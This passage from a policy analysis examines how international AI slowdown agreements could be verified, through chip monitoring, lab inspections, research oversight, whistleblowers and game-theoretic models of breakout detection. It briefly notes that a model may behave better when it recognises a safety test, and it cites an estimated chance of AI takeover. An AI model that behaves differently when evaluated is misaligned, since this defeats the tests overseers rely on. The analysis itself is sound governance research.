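3. **Sensors outside the chips**, such as power meters, show whether the declared work adds up to the total. Trusted computers rerun parts of it to check that the declarations are accurate.
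4. **Whistleblower programmes** give staff a safe and narrow way to report a violation.
5. **Interviews** with staff may bring out inconsistencies.
6. **National intelligence** looks for violations without needing the other side's permission.

An operator might exploit a flaw in its chips' security features to make the chips report false workloads. The taps are separate devices that both sides have vetted, and their records would not match the reports. If the operator got around the taps too, the extra work would still use electricity and chip time. Defeating all the equipment would take a team of engineers, any of whom might talk. A small, loyal team might keep the secret from colleagues and spies but would still have to defeat the equipment.

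This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If a cheat had a 30% chance of getting past each of six independent layers, its chance of getting past all six would be 0.07%. If one weakness, such as access to the building at night, defeated all three technical layers together, there would in effect be four layers, and the chance would be 0.8%. The power measurements are a reason for caution about the third layer in particular. Mauricio Baker co-wrote both studies. A power meter adds little unless the trusted computers are also rerunning the work.

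The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues think checks on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, including building a data centre that both sides have verified. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned trial in which an independent team would attack the company's equipment and publish the results, including failures. One target is to estimate how much computing an H100 does from its power use, with an error of at most 10%.

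Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which suits a cap of 10^26 FLOP or more. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need the same assurance for much smaller and shorter jobs.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

An agreement may also require safety tests before a model's release. A developer could then submit a harmless model for the test and release a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside an enclave that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the weights and code are the same as in deployment. Combined with recorded traffic, the procedure could be:

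1. Before the test, the developer hashes the model's weights, its code and its standing instructions, and gives the inspectors the resulting string.
2. The enclave hashes what it has loaded, runs the test and signs a statement containing the string, the version of the test and the score.
3. After release, the inspectors choose recorded replies at random. The sealed computers rerun them using the files that match the string.

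If the replies match, the tested model almost certainly produced them, and the inspectors can establish this without seeing its weights. The sampling formula applies here too. If an untested model wrote 1% of the replies, checking a few hundred would probably reveal it, provided the check always recognised that model's replies.

Companies often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different hash. The noise-tolerant check that Karvonen and colleagues developed could detect that the compressed version had replaced the original, but the agreement would have to state whether each compressed or updated version needs its own test. The third step would miss models that a company uses only internally, unless taps also covered the company's own traffic. Cankaya's list of possible rules includes requiring approval for internal use.

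This procedure would show that the test was genuine, but not that it was a good test. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. The developer could register its own tools along with the weights, but customers may later add better ones.

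## Inspecting laboratories and monitoring research

Researchers can often test a new training method on so few chips that satellites and power meters would not detect the work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, which eight such chips can perform in about 35 hours. The chip rules in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not cover that work, because the register starts at 16 H100-equivalents and the reporting duty at 10^22 FLOP. The draft therefore also restricts some research directly.

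Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so developers still need a lot of chips to find out which are worth using. Monitoring chips therefore covers the late stages of research better than the early ones. It also reveals little about what a company has decided to build, or how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of AI firms that agree to slow down, shows that the longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement.

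Harack and colleagues leave intentions out of their study of verification because nobody can observe them. Inspectors can look for the plans, messages and experiments that result from intentions, but they must enter the laboratory to do so.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, examine equipment, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They would see about as much as the company's head of security, but could not change anything.

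Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, according to Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety. The companies also keep logs of their experiments, so they would mainly have to give inspectors access. Nobody could read all of this material, but inspectors could have AI agents search it for possible violations.

If the agreement forbade AI systems from carrying out AI research by themselves, an inspector might sort the week's computing jobs by size, read the code and messages for the largest, and ask the engineer who submitted it what it was for. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and stop those agents from starting training runs. If the agreement limited further training of finished models, inspectors would test each model before and after. They could object to a large gain in general ability but allow training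 that made the model safer or more useful in medicine.

Choussat and Khoja argue that human inspectors are good enough for a slowdown to start now and that only political will is missing. They are responding to the view that a slowdown must wait for years of research on tamper-proof, privacy-preserving monitoring. Inspections might support a slowdown lasting many years, and the two countries could use that time to develop better tools.

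The argument is fairly convincing for a known company, since hundreds of people can hardly work on a forbidden model without writing to each other about it. To find projects elsewhere, it relies on chip records and satellites. But nobody has tried anything on this scale. METR, which evaluates AI models, used one employee for three weeks in its first embedded exercise, according to a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of its staff.

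A government could also move the forbidden work to a military site. In a discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that inspectors would never see classified facilities. The reply was that states would still know where large numbers of chips were, and that refusing to admit inspectors would justify sabotage, as with nuclear enrichment plants. That reply weakens the claim that inspectors are enough, because the system would then depend on threats of sabotage. The United States has classified data centres too, and China could use the same justification against them.

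### What inspectors would learn

Access on this scale makes the trade-off between transparency and security severe. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that evidence about a single training run can also show how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Data that seem harmless today may reveal more when a future AI system analyses them. A government that fears this will share less, which makes its rival less certain and gives it a reason to ask for more access.

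Daley therefore wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Whole-Lab Inspection as proposed has almost no filterability. He concedes that nobody knows whether filtering can work against a state.

Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat, while foreign governments can bribe staff or hack the network. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon copy its methods. War on the Rocks (2025) likewise described the leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese".

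That is a reasonable point about today's companies, but inspections could still reveal much more. A spy gets fragments and cannot always tell whether they are genuine, while an inspector would get everything, continuously and with the company's confirmation. Inspectors' access could also help a saboteur. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if inspections broke down, states could slow each other by secretly corrupting training data, and someone who had read the code for a year would know how to do it.

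They also compare their proposal with the work of the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors learned much less than the proposed ones would. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recall in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years under the 1987 missile treaty. The Americans checked what left the gate but did not read the engineers' mail.

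Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control entirely. They expect American law to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies do not have to. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They would deny China chips and chip-making tools instead. Whole-Lab Inspection partly answers the first argument, because American inspectors in Chinese companies would not have to rely on Chinese courts to find a violation. It does not help if China keeps them out of the relevant building. Chip controls are also hard to enforce, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how smugglers and cloud customers get around the present ones.

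### Monitoring research

An agreement might go further and prohibit some research. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support such a ban. He does not settle which research it should cover, but his candidates include general-purpose methods for making models more capable, the design of better AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered sites, which would help a violator avoid detection. The possible violators he considers are a secret state project, a known company, and academics working without permission.

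The table gives his main proposals. He ranks them by an informal weighing of costs and benefits and gives no detection rates.

| What is monitored | Means | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers and intelligence services | Probably the most effective methods, and well established |
| What researchers and officials know | Interviews, perhaps with lie detectors | Interviews are easy to start; lie detectors are unproven and could at most prompt further investigation |
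| Code and experiments at declared companies | AI reviewers that report only suspected violations | Among the best methods for declared companies, if inspectors can be sure that the reviewer sees everything and is not fooled |
| Planned research | Registration and review in advance | Mainly prevents accidental violations |
| Compliance inside a company | Signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
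| Training on known chips | Review of the code for unfamiliar methods | Especially valuable, but does not cover secret data centres |
| AI models doing research | Software that screens prompts and replies | Also among the best methods, but users can disguise their work and nearly all relevant chips need coverage |
| New models | Outside tests for unexplained improvement | Can show only that someone should investigate |

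Reviewing training code can help inspectors detect forbidden research even when the experiments are small. A secret team could invent a better training method on eight chips, but it would need a large cluster to get much benefit from it. If inspectors review the code for every large run on known clusters, an unfamiliar method would reveal the earlier research. The team could avoid this only if it also had a large secret data centre.

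Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over research. A secret project today needs chips and experts, who are rare and may reveal the project, but later it may need only chips. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. A drop that large seems more plausible for companies, which need investors and customers, than for a project that a government has ordered.

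### Interviews, tracking and whistleblowers

Relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands. David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model.

*Article IX* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would take advantage of the small number of specialists in this research. It would let an international body interview people who used to do research that is now restricted, or who work in neighbouring fields, and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. The body could also place auditors in selected organisations. Inspectors would have reason to investigate if, for example, several leading specialists left their jobs in the same month and moved to the same remote town.

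Inspectors could interview colleagues separately about what they had worked on since the ban, then compare their answers with each other and with the company's records. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from the inspectors, but few people would reveal a secret government project in front of a government official. In January 2003 the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the Iraqis his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present.

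Whistleblowers can choose when and to whom they talk, but they need protection and a reason to take the risk. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would pay no fine, so the parties would have to fund the reward themselves. They could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

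The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each of 50 staff independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. If the project had only five staff, with AI systems in a data centre doing the research, the chance would be about 10%. Governments also choose loyal people for secret work, so the real chances may be lower.

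Tracking would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who left the field years ago might still have to report a change of job or a long trip. A list of a country's best AI researchers and their movements would also help a foreign intelligence service recruit some of them, or a government silence them. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research, and considers these risks much lower with whistleblower programmes.

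The harm to science would depend largely on how clearly the agreement defined forbidden research. Safety researchers often study how models acquire new abilities, which could look like an attempt to improve them. Scher's list includes review before publication, which has a precedent in the American law that makes information on nuclear weapons design secret by default. *Article IX* requires penalties, and a note beside it suggests that states could treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If the boundary were unclear and the penalties severe, many researchers would probably avoid the whole area, including safety work. The draft does provide a way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

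The parties could limit the intrusion by tracking only the few hundred people able to lead a very large training run, but this would miss many people who could invent a new method using eight chips.

### Making the research public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency" for Plan A. China, the United States and everyone else would be able to see nearly all frontier research as it happened, so few secrets would be left to guard.

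Companies would develop models only in special research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that the logs were complete. The models' weights and some of the data would go into a database that no human could read. The code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a second database. Anyone could ask an AI system to search it, and the answers would be public. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the data centres and run their own experiments on unfinished models.

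To protect the weights, the plan limits data leaving the site to about one megabyte a second. Even a thief using the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to extract a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The limit would only delay a theft, but the public would also have a copy of all the data that left the site.

Spies would have little reason to steal algorithms that anyone could look up, though they would still want the weights. Secret projects would benefit too, since they could use the same algorithms. The project offers very rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak:

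- 67% under total transparency
- 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded area and auditors published edited reports
- 14% if researchers could not leave the area or communicate with anyone outside

The project's members say they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts. On these figures, the guarded area with edited reports would still leak almost half of the progress, because researchers go home and remember what they have seen. The project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and it expects public scrutiny to improve regulation. It would also slow work on new algorithms so that there is less to leak.

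Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because they could not keep them to themselves. The plan gives the example of models that reason in a form humans cannot read. Companies may now research these because they fear that a rival will develop them first. With open research, they would see any serious attempt and could copy the result. Lagging companies would catch up, which the project welcomes because it would spread power more widely. Companies would presumably still compete over chips, data and customers.

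The post on Planned Obsolescence argues that rules would be almost trivial to check under full transparency. METR currently sends companies a questionnaire in which each question must relate clearly to a particular risk. Lawyers and press officers review the answers, and the companies decide what METR may publish. One of the author's friends compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Yet the author expects governments to settle for something closer to today's audits, because full transparency would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project also expects opposition from leading companies and much of the US government. It adds that companies might avoid some safety research if they could no longer hide embarrassing results.

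More transparency does not always make a race easier to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. If news travels too slowly, neither firm can count on the other to respond when it stops, and both may race forever. But when news travels faster, each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that when the firms trust each other moderately, better transparency can at first eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough. If states behave similarly, a small increase in openness could be worse than none, although a treaty with a common starting date might reduce the temptation to wait.

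### Challenge inspections and automatic triggers

An agreement also needs a way to investigate a specific suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory at short notice, and the other party may not refuse. Scher notes that no state has used this right. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States led air strikes instead of requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that it should have requested one.

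Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the requirement that one state formally accuse another, which states avoid when a great power protects the suspect. Other reasons probably contribute. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a worried state first ask the treaty's Executive Council for clarification, which is less hostile. A search that finds nothing also makes the accuser look foolish and the suspect innocent. The suspect can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, which gives it time to remove evidence and would let an AI laboratory delete many files.

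Andersson Sundén and colleagues developed their alternative at a workshop of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. It has three elements:

1. A global network continuously monitors electricity use, exports of chips and patterns in cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors pay routine visits to the most important facilities and also go where the network has found an anomaly or a state has asked them to.
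3. A large enough anomaly in compute use triggers a challenge inspection automatically, so no government has to make an accusation.

The proposed organisation would resemble the chemical weapons body, which has about 100 international inspectors and long experience of working with industry. The monitoring network is modelled on that of the nuclear test ban organisation, whose 337 facilities monitor for signs of explosions. The automatic trigger is not drawn from either organisation. Under the test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, a state would have to request an inspection and win 30 of 51 votes on the executive council.

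With an automatic trigger, the parties would have their political argument earlier, when they decide what counts as an anomaly. Governments would also not know in advance how many inspections they were accepting. If the network checked 1,000 data centres a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would cause an average of one needless inspection a day. Governments have disagreed over far smaller numbers. In the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to Daley. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

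Qualified inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. Inspection rules would need frequent revision, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

The proposed treaty would have many parties, and an agreement between only the United States and China would probably look different. In *Who Watches?*, another study from the workshop, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements in the centre's database. International bodies carry out nine of the 13 challenge procedures, though they run only about a fifth of all the arrangements. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of laboratories and build an international inspectorate over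 time. Until the inspectorate existed, Washington and Beijing would need a joint office to run the trigger, or one of them would again have to make the accusation.

Like other chip monitoring, the network would also miss small experiments. An experiment on eight chips would not register as an anomaly, so inspectors would have to learn about it from routine visits, the laboratory's records or someone who worked there.

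## How quickly a violation must be found

Evidence of a breakout (a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limits) helps the other party only while it can still respond. Suppose two states pause AI development and require inspectors to find any violation within a year. Twelve months into the pause, the state that is behind secretly starts to advance, and it catches up with the leader 8.6 months later. Inspectors who discover this in the tenth month of the violation have met the one-year deadline, but the leader has already lost its lead.

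*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through this example in an economic model of a pause between two countries. It calculates how the response window changes during the pause, and when the monitoring that window requires becomes too expensive for the countries to accept.

### Why the window shrinks

In the model, a country's compute grows from a starting level K₀ to

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

after t months. Gan sets g at (ln 2)/6, so compute doubles every six months, a little faster than the seven months that Epoch AI estimates for the world as a whole. The speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips make it twice as fast.

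One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, for instance by adopting the leader's algorithms or training on the output of its models. With δ at 0.106, this learning closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

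During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Meanwhile, they keep adding chips. A follower that cheats later starts from the same capability with more compute and catches up sooner. It needs 12 months if it cheats at the start, 8.61 months after a year of pause and 5.74 months after two years. Inspectors have to find the breakout within

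response window = catch-up time − delay in acting,

where the delay is the time the leader needs to restart its own development after a discovery. A government that compared only the two countries' best models would not notice that its window was shrinking.

### What both sides would pay for monitoring

Gan gives each country the same illustrative values. Survival is worth 1, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

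| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value to that country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A successful breakout is worth 0.7 more to a state than pausing. If the other side discovers the breakout in time and restarts development, both race, and the state that cheated ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had complied. A state therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

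Suppose monitoring would detect a breakout at a rate of m findings per month. The chance of a finding within w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires a higher rate. With a 12-month window, the minimum rate is 0.032 findings per month, at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The agreement can hold only if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either party gains from cooperating:

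27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5.

This holds if w is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With no delay in acting, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
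| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for inspections. Even before month 18.9, the condition only makes cooperation possible, because both governments will still race if each expects the other to.

Deterrence in the model also requires less monitoring than a nervous government might want. With the least monitoring that deters breakouts, any breakout attempted would still have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost about 5.2 even at the start of the pause, more than three times what cooperation is worth to the countries. The example therefore works only for governments that trust their rival to weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes.

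### What changes the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to act | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to act | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

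If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. If it costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. Deterrence continues after that because a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, which comes after 36 months in the example.

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, but real inspectors may report an unexplained cluster or an unfamiliar piece of code, and the parties may argue over what it means. Two months of argument would delay action and shorten the agreement by eight months. Negotiators could limit the delay by agreeing in advance on what evidence justifies a restart.

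The term on safety research requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. When he applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the table of values, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breaking out less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

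The agreement is hardest to sustain between similar rivals. If the follower starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, its own research alone closes the gap in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

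China is probably closer to the United States than the follower in the main example is to the leader. That follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, the speed it would reach with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a seventh of what the five largest American owners held. If research speed depended only on compute, China's would be about 38% of the American speed. Gan's agreement lasts 8.0 months with a follower at 27% of the leader's speed and 2.5 months with one at 42%.

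### A five-year pause

Plan A would pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. With the main example's inputs, the agreement could hold for at most the first 18.9 of those 60 months. Planning a longer pause would not extend that limit, because it depends on how fast the window for finding a violation shrinks.

The comparison is loose because Gan's countries pause when AI can automate software engineering, whereas Plan A pauses when AI matches the best human experts, the point at which Gan's model ends. Under Plan A, the two countries would also be working from the same published research, so neither might have much of a lead. If they are equal, a country that cheats is ahead immediately, and the window for finding the violation is the time it needs to build a decisive lead. Suppose that lead equals the progress a country would make in 12 months at full speed from the start of the pause. The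 window is then 12 months at first and 3.9 months after two years, and the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If compute kept doubling every six months for five years, the formula would give a window of about 16 days.

Limiting the growth of chips would slow this down. The next table applies the same equation for equal rivals to other growth rates, assuming the new rate starts when the pause does and nothing else changes.

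| Compute doubles every | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 | 4 |
| 6 months | 12.0 | 12 |
| 12 months | 14.0 | 28 |
| 24 months | 15.5 | 60 |
| No growth | 17.3 | No limit |

On these figures, a five-year pause would work only if compute doubled no more than about once every two years. This is a strong argument for including chip production in a pause, even though the extra chips would be in declared data centres and would not break any rule on training.

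More compute also makes development faster once the pause ends. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that after a year's pause, a laboratory could match its earlier pace of research with 12.5% of its compute instead of half. In the paper's main example, a leader that restarts after 36 months makes progress in 3.6 months that would have taken 18. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that the collapse of an agreement could therefore lead to a very fast takeoff.

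Chip limits would not stop the clock completely, because algorithms also improve. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, derives a deadline for inspectors from the longest training run worth starting. If chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run later. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is

T = 1/(growth in hardware + growth in algorithms + growth in spending),

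with each growth rate in logarithms. At today's rates, T is about 4.5 months. Under a strict treaty, hardware might improve by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives about two years. Better algorithms account for about four-fifths of the growth that remains, and a cap on chips does not directly control them.

Parshall also estimates how many inspections would meet the two-year deadline in the United States. A cheat could hide clusters of 16 H100s at businesses that already use a lot of electricity, and about 235,000 of these are large enough. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 such clusters, and some 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in time. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. If the cheat had only 4.5 months to finish the run, it would need more than five times as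 many sites, so the yearly number of visits would stay roughly the same. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

These figures assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data and that every visit to a hidden site succeeds. They also leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid. A rival government could falsify the data or use a military base, so its secret projects would be harder to find than a private company's.

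### Hidden chips and declared chips

*Introducing Plan A* allows a decade or more for a project on hidden chips, while Gan's catch-up time is much shorter. The two figures are compatible because Gan's is for a follower, which only has to reach a level the leader has already reached and can learn from the leader on the way. A hidden project would have to go well beyond the level AI had reached at the pause, without large amounts of compute.

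The time available to find a violation also depends on where the violator gets its chips. Gan assumes that the secret programme's compute grows at the same rate as everyone else's. If inspectors ensured that all new chips went to monitored data centres, a hidden stock would stay about the same size, and the time available would shrink only as algorithms improved. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave around a million of today's chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

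The model better fits a state that uses its declared data centres for forbidden training. Those centres would hold most of the new chips, but network taps and sampling there could reveal a large training run within days if the equipment works. A treaty could therefore set a short deadline for detecting misuse of declared chips, tightening it as compute grows, and a longer deadline for finding hidden chips.

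### Testing the model

Most of the physical inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at 4–8 months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gives an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of AI takeover as examples and stresses its uncertainty about both. The share of progress that comes from learning follows from these guesses. With a 12-month catch-up time, a simplified version of the model puts that share at 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one.

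The dates are useless as forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values the two governments place on survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 does not correspond to any real budget either, and halving or doubling it changes the result from month 31.8 to never.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust. In every variation that starts with a window, the window is shorter after two years, and Gan proves that the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero if its compute keeps growing while neither country advances. Cheaper monitoring and a quicker response always help. The length of the takeoff hardly matters, since doubling it to 36 months moves the date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

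The leader might also cheat. Gan's model does not calculate how long the follower would then have to respond, but assumes 12 months throughout. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4. The limit stays at month 18.9 if the leader has to complete the whole 18-month takeoff before its advantage is decisive.

Being overtaken also may not mean defeat. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The 12-month window therefore matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or a threat.

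The model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the security risk of openness, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A government that fears what inspectors will learn may refuse more access long before its budget runs out, so the true limit could come earlier. Openness might also help the follower learn faster. In Gan's calculations, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Publishing all research, as Plan A proposes, would make violations easier to find, but it would probably also shorten the catch-up time and so leave less time to find them.

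The threat to restart has to be believable. In the main example, a leader that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But the AI Futures Project's scenario has much higher risks. When Gan uses those risks, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join the race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough for the threat to work, but the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. A response less risky than a race, such as sanctions, might be credible sooner.

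## Answering violations, changing the terms and leaving

Suppose a power meter at a declared data centre records twice as much electricity as the declared work should need. The cause could be a faulty meter, an unreported upgrade or a forbidden training run. Someone has to find the cause and decide whether it broke the agreement, and the other parties then have to choose a response. An agreement can give these tasks to an international agency, to a technical body that the main parties control, or to each government separately.

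### From an anomaly to a verdict

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known agency with this role. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which decides by simple majority whether a state has broken its inspection agreement and reports any breach to the UN Security Council. No member has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although China and Russia voted against.

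Answering a violation through an agency can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the board declared a breach in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. European governments were negotiating with Iran for much of that time, so quicker votes alone would not have removed the delay. But four years is far longer than the months available for answering an AI breakout in Gan's model.

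The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets shorter deadlines. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Once the council calls an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. If the council agreed at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the complaint.

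The council might well not agree, because all its active decisions need consensus and the draft makes no exception for an accused member. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 states on the council vote against it within 12 hours.

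The draft avoids the deadlock by letting parties act without a verdict. The technical body passes everything it learns to both governments, and any party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation may act alone as a last resort. In a dispute between the two main parties, each would therefore judge the other, but with better evidence than its own intelligence services could supply.

| | International agency | Technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Each state |
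|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the facts | The agency's inspectors | The body's inspectors, with American and Chinese intelligence | National intelligence and inspectors |
| Who decides | A board of governments | The United States and China | Each government |
| Vote needed | Simple majority at the IAEA | Consensus | None |
| Who can block a finding | A majority of the votes cast | Either of the two | Nobody, but no other state has to accept it |

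The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows what can happen when each side judges compliance for itself. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the dispute lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

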